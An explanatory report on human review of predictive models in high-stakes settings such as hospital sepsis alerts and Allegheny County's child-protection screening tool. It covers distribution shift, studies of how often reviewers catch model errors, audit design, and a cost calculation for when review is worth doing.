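# Human review of predictive models in high-stakes decisions when the input data change

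## Predictive models, human review and changes in input data

A predictive model turns data about a case into a probability, score, class or quantity that someone may act on. Hospitals run these models on patients' records to find people who are getting worse, child-protection agencies use them to score reports of neglect, and weather services use them to compute the chance of a storm. Because a wrong output can do serious harm, organisations commonly ask a person to examine the output before anyone acts on it. This examination is called review, and changing or replacing the output is called an override.

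Developers fit a predictive model to data from particular places and years. Later data may differ, and so may their relationship to the outcome. Either change is called a distribution shift. A shift can make a good model perform worse without any visible sign, and it can also disrupt the human review meant to catch the model's mistakes.

### From a score to an action

A score leads to action only once someone has chosen a threshold. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American medical-records company Epic Systems, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment saves lives. It scores every emergency or admitted patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes the hospital's threshold. A low threshold raises the model's sensitivity (the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert) but lowers its specificity (the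 share of patients without sepsis who don't trigger one).

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and calculated the threshold that would detect 60% of sepsis cases at each. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, even though every site had first tuned the model on its own patients. At those thresholds, a patient scoring 30 would trigger an alarm at the University of Michigan but not at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, so most alarms at every site were false.

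Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used its Family Screening Tool to help call screeners decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses administrative records to compute a score from 1 to 20. Under the current rules, as described by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the software preselects an investigation if the score is 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the household. It preselects dismissal if the score is 12 or below and every child is aged seven or older. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the automatic "screen in" default in 61% of the referrals it applied to between December 2016 and November 2018.

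Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will come to harm within two years. The developers fitted the model to predict whether a judge would order the child's removal from home within two years of the report, a narrower outcome that they could find in the records. A change in judges' decisions would therefore change the model's accuracy even if nothing had changed in the families.

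### Four ways to arrange review

The most demanding arrangement is to check every output before anyone acts on it. Allegheny's intake office comes close, since a person decides each of its more than 80 referrals a day. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues that oversight can matter most at this stage, when a person can still step in before the output takes effect. But staff must spend time on every case, including the great majority where the model was right.

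A service can instead check only selected outputs. Sepsis alerts work this way in practice, because only patients who score above a threshold get a second look. A nurse who assesses each flagged patient can dismiss false alarms, but this review will miss a septic patient with a low score. Ordinary care may still find that patient. Any selection rule has the same limitation, because errors in the outputs it leaves out go unreviewed.

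After decisions have been made, an auditor can estimate how often the model is wrong by independently checking a random set of cases, called an audit sample. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate and says samples should include both positive and negative outcomes. An audit usually comes too late to help the people in the sampled cases, but it provides an unbiased estimate of the error rate. A record of overrides cannot provide this because it contains only the errors that reviewers noticed, along with some correct outputs that they wrongly changed.

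The least demanding form of review is to monitor aggregate performance without examining individual cases. Reviewers track the number of alerts each month, the share that staff override, and how the predicted rate of events compares with the actual rate. How soon this reveals a problem depends on how soon outcomes are known. A hospital knows within days whether a patient had sepsis, while Allegheny's developers would wait two years for the full outcome of a referral.

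Most services will want some mixture, and two quantities describe how well its reviewers perform. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs under review that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs under review that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. Review also cannot make up for a bad model, and the EDPS advises against putting into production any system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

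One reason reviewers catch few errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough scrutiny. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result: commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because no prompt came. The septic patient with a low score is at risk from an omission error.

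The effect can be large even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions and planted errors in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the figures show that the bias exists and can be strong, but not how large it is in ordinary practice.

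### Three kinds of shift

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines a shift as any difference in the joint distribution p(x, y) between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to. Here x stands for the inputs, such as a patient's age and blood results, and y for the outcome. The practical consequences of a shift depend on which part of the distribution changed.

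In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while p(y | x), the chance of the outcome given the inputs, stays the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a prostate-cancer model developed mainly on younger men and then used in ordinary clinics, where the age mix is different. They call this a population shift. In principle, a model that has learned the true relation between inputs and outcome still works after the shift, but real models learn that relation best where they had the most data. Suppose a model is wrong for 4% of patients under 65 and 12% of older ones. If older patients go from a quarter of the total to three quarters, the overall error rate rises from 6% to 10%, even though the error rate in each group is unchanged.

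In a prevalence shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, so p(y) changes, but cases with and without the outcome look the same as before. Machine-learning texts often call this label shift. For example, far more patients have influenza in January than in July, but their fever and cough are much the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that the label shift assumption suits problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

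Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives a medical example in its table. Older blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost exclusively in patients having a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in a variety of conditions, so a positive result is now weaker evidence of a heart attack. Changed definitions have a similar effect, and hospitals have revised their criteria for sepsis more than once. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to repair. When the meaning of the labels has changed, Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or relabelling some of the data.

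Statistical tests can pick up some of these changes, but a pure concept shift may leave the inputs looking exactly as they did.

### Odd cases and broken software

An out-of-distribution case is a single case unlike those the model was built on. It can appear even when the input data as a whole have not shifted. The EDPS gives the example of an automated welfare system processing an applicant whose income records conflict with the declared income, or whose hardship is undocumented. The system should pass such a case to a person to decide, which is called deferral. The EDPS warns against assuming that this will happen automatically, since a system without an explicit handover mechanism may continue processing the case.

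The mix of cases can also change without any single case being unusual. If influenza becomes rarer, for example, each patient still resembles many in the model's training data. A reviewer who checks cases one at a time for anything unusual is therefore unlikely to notice the change.

The use of "out-of-distribution" varies. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* applies it to any use of a model on data that differ from the training data. The simulations in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* make a related distinction between a stream made up entirely of images of merely adequate quality, a type already present in the source data, and a stream of images too poor to have appeared there. The narrower sense of the term is more useful for organising review, because a person needs to decide a single odd case, whereas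 a changed stream requires a decision about the model.

A software fault is a different problem. During the first year of the Allegheny tool, a glitch caused the system to report some risk scores incorrectly. The families had not changed, and neither had the link between their records and later removals. The remedy for such a fault is to fix the software. However, the distinction between a software fault and a shift in the data is not always clear. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that deteriorated suddenly after a switch to different data management software. The new software recorded identical measurements in a subtly different form. The researchers count this as a shift because the model was receiving different data, even though the patients had not changed and no program had crashed. Modifying the data input solved the problem.

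### The same test at two levels of illness

A hypothetical hospital service produces one output for each of 10,000 patients a month, using a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At first 10% of the patients are ill, but later only 2% are. Ill and well patients each look the same as before, so this is a pure prevalence shift, and the test's sensitivity and specificity don't change.

| Each month, out of 10,000 patients | 10% ill | 2% ill |
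|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 200 |
| Ill, with an alarm | 800 | 160 |
| Ill, without an alarm | 200 | 40 |
| Well, with an alarm | 900 | 980 |
| All alarms | 1,700 | 1,140 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |
| Wrong outputs of either sort | 1,100 (11.0%) | 1,020 (10.2%) |

An alarm that was right almost half the time is now right one time in seven. But the overall error rate has fallen slightly, so a manager who watched only that rate would conclude that the service had improved.

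The calculation is shorter with odds. An alarm is eight times as likely in an ill patient as in a well one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of illness by eight. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49, or 14%.

Real sepsis alerts are close to the lower figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of patients who scored above a threshold of 25 in the hospitals it covers developed sepsis, or about six false alarms for each true one. Counting individual scores instead of patients gives about 24 false alarms for each true one.

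The shift also damages calibration, which is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the event. Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to give higher scores to people who will have the event than to people who will not. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart-disease risk that discriminate almost equally well, one well calibrated and one that overstated risk. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20%, the calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other model would select 206.

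In the invented service, a display that still shows "47%" beside each alarm would overstate the risk more than threefold. Someone who knew the new prevalence could correct the figure by rescaling the odds, so statisticians consider a pure prevalence shift relatively easy to fix.

Changes in prevalence alone may be uncommon, because the kind of illness may well change along with the amount. In the study by Wong and colleagues, sepsis was much less common at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at the University of Michigan (2.2% of visits against 5.9%), so a smaller share of MetroHealth's alarms should have been correct. The share was in fact larger, 20% against 13%, because specificity was far higher at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model works better for infections acquired outside hospital than for those that begin in hospital, and the two sites differ in their mix of these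 infections.

An outbreak would reverse the change in the invented example. When illness rises from 2% to 10%, alarms rise from 1,140 to 1,700 a month, and staff who had ten minutes for each alarm have under seven. The number of ill patients without an alarm, whom nobody is reviewing, rises from 40 to 200. This kind of pressure has occurred in practice. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained of too many.

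The reviewers may also be getting worse at the job, because they learned when to distrust the model from the old data. *From model failure to system harm* cites the argument that a clinician's presence achieves little without the knowledge, attention, authority and opportunity to intervene. A review plan based on last year's error rate, the share of errors reviewers caught and the minutes they spent per case could be wrong about all three. It would then be unclear how much checking is worth doing, and of which cases.

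## Measuring what reviewers catch when a model fails

Several research groups have studied how many errors reviewers catch when they work with models that the researchers know to be wrong, mostly in artificial settings. The results differ a good deal, and some of the differences are relevant to how a review should be designed.

### A heart-sound model that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with suggestions from an AI system that got worse during the task. The paper describes the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents still working under supervision. The researchers told participants the system was 96% accurate, a figure based on a published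 heart-sound model, but had edited the suggestions by hand to produce the errors they wanted.

| Recordings | Accuracy of the suggestions | Errors planted | Participants' accuracy with the suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81%, below the system's |
| 11–20 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above the system's, below unassisted accuracy |
| 21–30 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above the system's, below unassisted accuracy |
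| 31–40 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58%, below unassisted accuracy |

Half of the participants saw the suggestion before they heard the recording. The other half heard the recording first and committed to an answer, which they could revise after seeing the suggestion. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to protect people from bad suggestions.

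The first answers also measured unassisted accuracy, which did not change significantly over the four blocks of ten, so participants could evidently tell a normal heart from an abnormal one about as well at the end as at the beginning. But from the second block onwards, when the system was right half the time or less, they were less accurate with its suggestions than without them, even though they were free to ignore them.

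Because every suggestion in the last block was wrong, accuracy in that block is also the catch rate. Participants rejected 58% of the wrong suggestions, only slightly better than chance. The first block gives a rough estimate of the wrongful override rate. Nine of its ten suggestions were right, so an accuracy of 81% implies that participants rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct ones, depending on how often they caught the single error.

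In the last block, participants who committed to an answer before seeing the suggestion gave correct final answers 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. With 24 people in each group, this is a weak reason to prefer showing the suggestion first. But it does count against assuming that an independent first answer will protect a reviewer, since many of these participants abandoned theirs.

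Schlicker and colleagues look for an explanation in participants' confidence. Participants who judged first became less confident in their initial answers as the session went on, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the system. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system may have concluded that they themselves were wrong.

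Few participants realised that the system was failing. Asked an open question afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned a decline in its reliability. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had. Many participants must therefore have corrected individual errors without concluding that the system as a whole was failing. A hospital that relied on its doctors to report a failing model could learn of the problem late. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can follow outputs across many patients, are better placed to notice.

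Everyone in the experiment met the four levels of reliability in the same order, so the effect of worsening advice cannot be separated from that of anything else that changed over the 40 recordings, such as tiredness. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation because unassisted accuracy stayed steady, though only one of the two groups provided that measure. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken, so they cannot say how much of that block's result came from the mismatch and how much from the wrong suggestions. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information, but they also had none of the competing demands of a ward.

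The study also simulated a malfunction rather than a natural shift in the data. The researchers chose recordings of similar difficulty for every block and changed the quality of the advice. In a real shift, the patients or the recordings would change too. Reviewers might then find the cases harder, which would lower the catch rate, or they might recognise that the cases were unusual and become more careful. The experiment measured how people respond to bad advice about ordinary cases, so it tested neither possibility.

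### Outcomes that contradicted the model

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether reviewers learn to distrust a bad model once they see how its cases turn out. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and showed each one 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

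Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

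| | Drug works equally for all | Drug works for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat and still believed them after 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug had a fair amount of benefit. Physicians who thought the AI system more reliable, or who were more positive about AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more closely, though only the first experiment measured this. A service therefore probably couldn't solve the problem by picking sceptical reviewers.

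The difficulty arose partly because the physicians' decisions determined what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much about recovery without the drug. When most patients get better anyway, someone who treats nearly all of them will see a long run of successes. Real services face the same problem whenever a decision affects the outcome. If a hospital gives antibiotics to everyone its sepsis model flags, its doctors cannot easily tell which of those patients would have stayed well without them.

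How far this counts against the physicians is debatable. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and had not been told whether anyone had validated the AI system. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been sensible under those conditions, much as doctors defer to clinical guidelines. The effectiveness ratings are harder to excuse, because by then the physicians had seen evidence from every patient. Doctors in ordinary practice would know a patient's history and could choose among more than two actions, so the experiments can't show how often they would catch a model's errors. But the results do make it risky to assume that feedback about outcomes will correct misplaced trust.

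### Lay users and unfamiliar data

A real shift would change the mix of cases, which neither of these experiments did. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, changed the mix by leaving part of each dataset out of the model's training. In two tasks about criminal defendants, they trained simple models on people aged about 25 or over and then applied them to younger people as well. In the third task, they trained a model to identify a person's profession from longer online biographies and then applied it to shorter ones. For each task, 1,296 crowdworkers made predictions about ten familiar and ten shifted cases.

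| Accuracy | Model, familiar cases | Model, shifted cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, shifted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of pretrial release? | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Which of five professions does a person have? | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

On familiar cases, people who had help from the model did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. The gap narrowed on shifted cases, partly because the model did worse on them, but assisted people did not reliably beat the model in any task.

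The crowdworkers' agreement with individual predictions is more revealing. In the pretrial task, they agreed with wrong predictions less often when the defendants were young, an apparent rise in the catch rate after a shift. The same drop in agreement occurred among participants who never saw the model's predictions while deciding, and who cannot have been catching its mistakes. At least part of the drop must therefore have come from the model and the crowdworkers making different errors about young defendants. Most groups also agreed less often with the model's correct predictions about young defendants, so the apparent rise in the catch rate came with more wrongful overrides. For professions, agreement with wrong predictions mostly did not change significantly.

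A second study, Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), examined people's reliance on models under covariate shift and had a contrasting result. According to Lai, Carton and colleagues' *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people relied on the model more on unfamiliar data, where it performed worse.

Reviewers do not necessarily become warier when the data change. Their response seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on how sure they are of their own judgement. Liu and colleagues suggest that short biographies left people less certain and so more willing to accept the model's answer. The researchers deliberately divided the data to make the model's accuracy fall sharply, and their participants were lay people who typically finished the whole exercise in under ten minutes. An experienced court official might behave quite differently.

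### Child-protection staff who overrode wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what trained staff did with faulty scores produced by the glitch in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, mentioned earlier. When the tool computed a score, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so part of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones that call screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation.

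A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the model should have computed, regardless of how well it predicted what happened to the child. Most of the differences were small.

Screeners paid attention to the tool but did not follow its scores blindly. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the referrals that would have qualified for its "mandatory" label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a referral with that label. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, against about 30% of the others. They investigated referrals that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score the tool displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

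Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top range of scores, overestimated referrals showed no such clear pattern. Screeners dismissed 43% of the referrals that the tool had wrongly labeled mandatory, compared with 34% of all referrals with that label, a modest difference. More than half of the false labels still led to an investigation. Screeners could have good reasons to dismiss a correctly scored referral, such as a recent investigation of the same family, so the 34% isn't a rate of wrongful overrides.

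Some evidence suggests that the overrides were right about the families as well as about the software. In the score range from 11 to 15, social workers went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score, but in only 15% of the others. This comparison checks the overrides against a later human decision, made by someone who had visited the family. It covers only the referrals that screeners chose to investigate, so it can't be used to estimate how many children they wrongly passed over.

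### What the screeners could see

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the screeners' success to the information they had. Screeners had access to what the caller had reported, which the tool did not use. They could also find the correct family history in the county's data system, because the fault affected only the inputs to the score. The participants in the other experiments mostly lacked this advantage. Vinas and colleagues gave their physicians only the labels and the recoveries. The crowdworkers who judged defendants had the same seven facts about each one as the model.

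The heart-sound experiment is an exception, and it suggests that access to independent evidence isn't enough. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and their first answers showed that they could use what they heard, but many switched to the system's answer when it differed from their own.

Several other differences between the studies could explain why the screeners resisted wrong scores. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, whereas 22 of the 48 heart-sound participants reported no professional experience. The Allegheny tool displayed a number from 1 to 20, which staff weighed along with other considerations, while the heart-sound system directly answered the question its users had to decide. The kind of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and equipment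 monitoring, and its opposite, algorithm aversion (ignoring a model after seeing it make mistakes), in forecasts of human behavior. The screeners were making such a forecast. But general distrust of the tool would have led them to override right and wrong scores alike, and they overrode the wrong ones more often.

Because the study was retrospective, De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary these conditions one at a time. They also ask whether screeners hired after the tool was introduced, who have never worked without it, would do as well.

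The type of failure probably matters too. A screener who opens the file can easily see that entries in a family's history are missing. After a concept shift, the file would be correct and the score would match it, but their relationship to what later happens to the child would have changed. A screener who compared the score with the records would find nothing wrong. The Allegheny results are therefore good evidence that experienced staff can compensate for faulty inputs, but much weaker evidence that they would compensate for a change in what the inputs predict.

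### Two standards of success

Whether review "worked" in these studies depends on what it is compared with. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards. One is that the person and the model together should be more accurate than the model alone, and the other is that they should be no less accurate than the person unaided.

While the system was working well, the heart-sound participants failed the first standard because they were 81% accurate and the system was 90% accurate. That standard is hard to meet with a good model. When a model is right nine times in ten, reviewers improve on it only if their catch rate is more than nine times their wrongful override rate. Once the system had deteriorated, participants easily met the first standard but failed the second, because their accuracy fell below their unaided accuracy. They did not meet both standards in any of the four blocks.

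An organisation can choose between the standards by asking what it would do without the review. If it would act on the model's outputs automatically, the reviewers need to beat the model. If staff would decide for themselves, as Allegheny's screeners did before 2016, the model should not make their decisions worse. A service that reports only that its reviewers improve on the model could be hiding a serious problem, since almost anyone can improve on a model that has broken down.

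In the Allegheny study, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's launch. Social workers opened a new case in 21% of investigations after the launch, up from 18% before. The increase is consistent with better choices about whom to investigate, but the study cannot establish how accurate screeners would have been on the same calls without the tool, or how accurate the tool would have been without them.

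### Measuring the two rates in a working service

To measure what its reviewers catch, a service needs the model's original output, the reviewer's final decision and an independent judgement of the right answer for each sampled case. The software must save the original output before anyone can change it. Whoever judges the right answer should not see the output or the reviewer's decision, because either could influence them. An audit sample can supply the cases, as long as it includes outputs the reviewer accepted.

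Suppose that staff in the invented hospital service review all 10,000 outputs a month, and that an auditor checks 500 of them at random. At the original level of illness 11% of outputs are wrong, so the sample should contain about 55 errors. The audit might look like this:

| | Output was wrong | Output was right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changed it | 22 | 18 |
| Reviewer accepted it | 33 | 427 |
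| Total | 55 | 445 |

Reviewers caught 22 of the 55 errors, a catch rate of 40%, and changed 18 of the 445 correct outputs, a wrongful override rate of 4%. Liu and colleagues call the 33 missed errors overtrust and the 18 wrongful overrides undertrust. A manager who looked only at the 40 changes might be reassured that most were right, but would not see the 33 missed errors, because reviewers accepted those outputs.

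These figures are also imprecise. The sample contains only 55 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 27% to 53%. The interval for the wrongful override rate is narrower, about 2% to 6%, because correct outputs are much more common. Review reduced the number of errors in the sample from 55 to 51, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The service would need about four times as many cases to halve the width of the intervals, and it could collect them over several months if neither the model nor the data changed in the meantime.

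If a model outputs quantities or scores, a reviewer can replace one wrong value with another. The service then has to decide beforehand how large an error counts as wrong, and credit the reviewer with a catch only if the new value falls within that limit. It should also count overestimates and underestimates separately. The Allegheny screeners were much better at recognising scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and a single catch rate would not have shown this difference.

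Establishing which decisions were correct can be the hardest part. In child protection, only the families that screeners select are investigated, so an auditor would need other evidence about the dismissed referrals, such as later reports. Where outcomes are slow or missing, a service can copy De-Arteaga and colleagues and recalculate past scores from corrected data. This can show how often staff overrode miscalculated scores, but it will not identify correctly calculated scores that predicted the wrong outcome.

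Measuring performance against the second standard requires a record of what people decide without the model. The service can hide the model's output for a random subset of cases, or ask reviewers for an answer before showing the output, as in the heart-sound experiment. Hiding the output gives the cleaner comparison, because reviewers who expect to see the model's answer soon may put less effort into their own. Even then, people who use a model every day may have lost some of their skill, so their unaided accuracy may be lower than it was before the model was introduced.

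An audit of a model that is working well can't show how reviewers would cope with a failing one. To test this, a service can take old cases with known answers, plant errors in some of the model's outputs, and have reviewers work through the cases outside live care. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to advice from decision aids, suggests using a library of curated test cases to show new users a system's strengths and weaknesses. The same library could be used to measure how often reviewers catch errors. The planted errors should resemble failures the service might face, such as missing laboratory results or a group of patients whom the model handles badly.

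Such a test can also avoid some of the problems in the published experiments. Varying the order of the good and bad periods between reviewers would separate the effect of the model's decline from that of fatigue or practice. Asking reviewers afterwards whether anything seemed wrong with the model, first in general terms and then directly, would show whether they had noticed the failure as well as the individual errors. But reviewers will know that no patient depends on their answers, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that call screeners may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse. A service should therefore compare the catch rate in the test with the rate in its live audit, for the same kind of error, before using the test to predict how reviewers would cope with a failure.

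## Calculating how much review a decision justifies

To work out whether human review is worth the cost, a service needs its reviewers' measured catch rate and wrongful override rate, the model's error rate, and a figure for the harm that each kind of mistake does.

### When a review pays

The last column below gives values for the invented hospital service, this time with a better model and more careful reviewers. Losses are in units of one review, and each mistake counts as a loss of 100.

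| Symbol | Meaning | Invented service |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that an output is wrong | 4% |
| d | Catch rate | 60% |
| f | Wrongful override rate | 3% |
| M | Loss from an error that nobody corrects | 100 |
| W | Loss from a wrongful override | 100 |
| c | Cost of one review | 1 |

Without review, the expected loss on each output is p·M. With review, the loss from missed errors is p·(1−d)·M, the loss from wrongful overrides is (1−p)·f·W, and the service pays c every time. Review pays if it lowers the total, which happens when

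p·d·M > (1−p)·f·W + c

The left side is the loss that corrections prevent. The right side is the loss from new mistakes plus the cost of the reviewer's time. Solving for p gives the break-even error rate, above which review pays:

p* = (f·W + c) / (d·M + f·W)

For the invented service, this is 4/63, or about 6.3%. Its model is wrong only 4% of the time, so reviewing every output costs more than it saves.

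### The invented service before and after a shift

Suppose a shift in the data then triples the error rate to 12%. The last column shows what happens if the reviewers also become half as good at catching errors.

| Each month, out of 10,000 outputs | 4% wrong, 60% caught | 12% wrong, 60% caught | 12% wrong, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Errors corrected | 240 | 720 | 360 |
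| Correct outputs changed to wrong ones | 288 | 264 | 264 |
| Loss prevented | 24,000 | 72,000 | 36,000 |
| Loss from wrongful overrides | 28,800 | 26,400 | 26,400 |
| Cost of reviewing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Net gain from review | −14,800 | 35,600 | −400 |

At the original error rate, the reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. They wrongly change only 3% of correct outputs, but there are 24 correct outputs for every wrong one. They would need to catch 97% of wrong outputs to break even.

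After the shift, the same reviewers save 35,600 units a month. But if their catch rate falls to 30%, the break-even error rate rises to 12.1%, just above the actual rate, and the saving disappears. A shift can raise the need for review while reducing the share of errors that reviewers catch. A manager who knew only that errors had tripled would probably order more review, which would save nothing at the lower catch rate.

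The catch rate could plausibly fall, given how often the heart-sound participants accepted bad suggestions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI system gave them a confident prediction. If a model remained confident after a shift, reviewers could therefore put the least effort into the predictions that most needed checking.

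The loss of 400 units means that this review is not the remedy for the 1,200 errors a month. The service still needs to address those errors, and it may need to repair the model or stop using it.

A shorter version of the rule can hide the effect of a shift. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads financial documents, recommends review when the error probability exceeds r + c/L, where L is the loss from an error and r is the probability that an item is still wrong after review. This version needs fewer measurements, but r combines missed errors with wrongful overrides, so it changes with p. In the invented service, r rises from 4.5% to 7.4% when the error rate triples, even if the reviewers are equally good. A manager who kept using the old value of r would expect review to gain about 65,200 units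 a month instead of 35,600.

### Wrongful overrides and higher stakes

Some published calculations leave out wrongful overrides. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a second check on caseworkers' decisions in the main US food-aid programme before the state pays any benefits. For reviews targeted by risk score, the simulation assumes that each check of one part of a case takes ten minutes, has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there, and never introduces new ones.

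That may be reasonable when a reviewer compares a typed wage with a payslip, but less so when the reviewer has to judge whether a patient is ill. If f were zero in the invented service, the break-even error rate would fall to 1.7%, and reviewing everything at the original error rate would gain 14,000 units instead of losing 14,800. A service that has not measured its wrongful override rate therefore can't tell whether its review produces a net gain.

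High stakes favour review only when a missed error is much worse than a wrongful override. If M and W rise together, the cost of reviewing becomes negligible and the break-even rate approaches f/(d + f), which is 4.8% here. Below that rate, reviewers add more mistakes than they remove, so higher stakes make review more harmful. But if M were 1,000 and W stayed at 100, the break-even rate would be 0.7%.

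The two losses can also depend on what the model predicted. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, warm enough to harm salmon. Its illustrative losses are 100 units for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the model predicts a safe day, its possible error is a miss, so M is 100 and W is 3. The two values are swapped if it predicts a warm day.

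With a perfect reviewer, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1% for a "safe" prediction or 33% for a "warm" one. With the invented service's reviewers, these thresholds would be 1.8% and 83%. They should check most "safe" predictions and almost never check "warm" ones.

### The cost-loss rule

Review is a precaution that costs money whether or not it turns out to be needed. Weather forecasters use a rule for such decisions. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability of the damaging event exceeds C/L. A council that can spend 10,000 on gritting roads to prevent 100,000 of ice damage should do so whenever the chance of ice is above 10%.

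*GenCast* (2023), a paper about an AI weather model, traces the rule to work published in 1952 and 1977. The paper suggests that ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 are typical for severe weather, which means many users should act even when the event probably won't happen.

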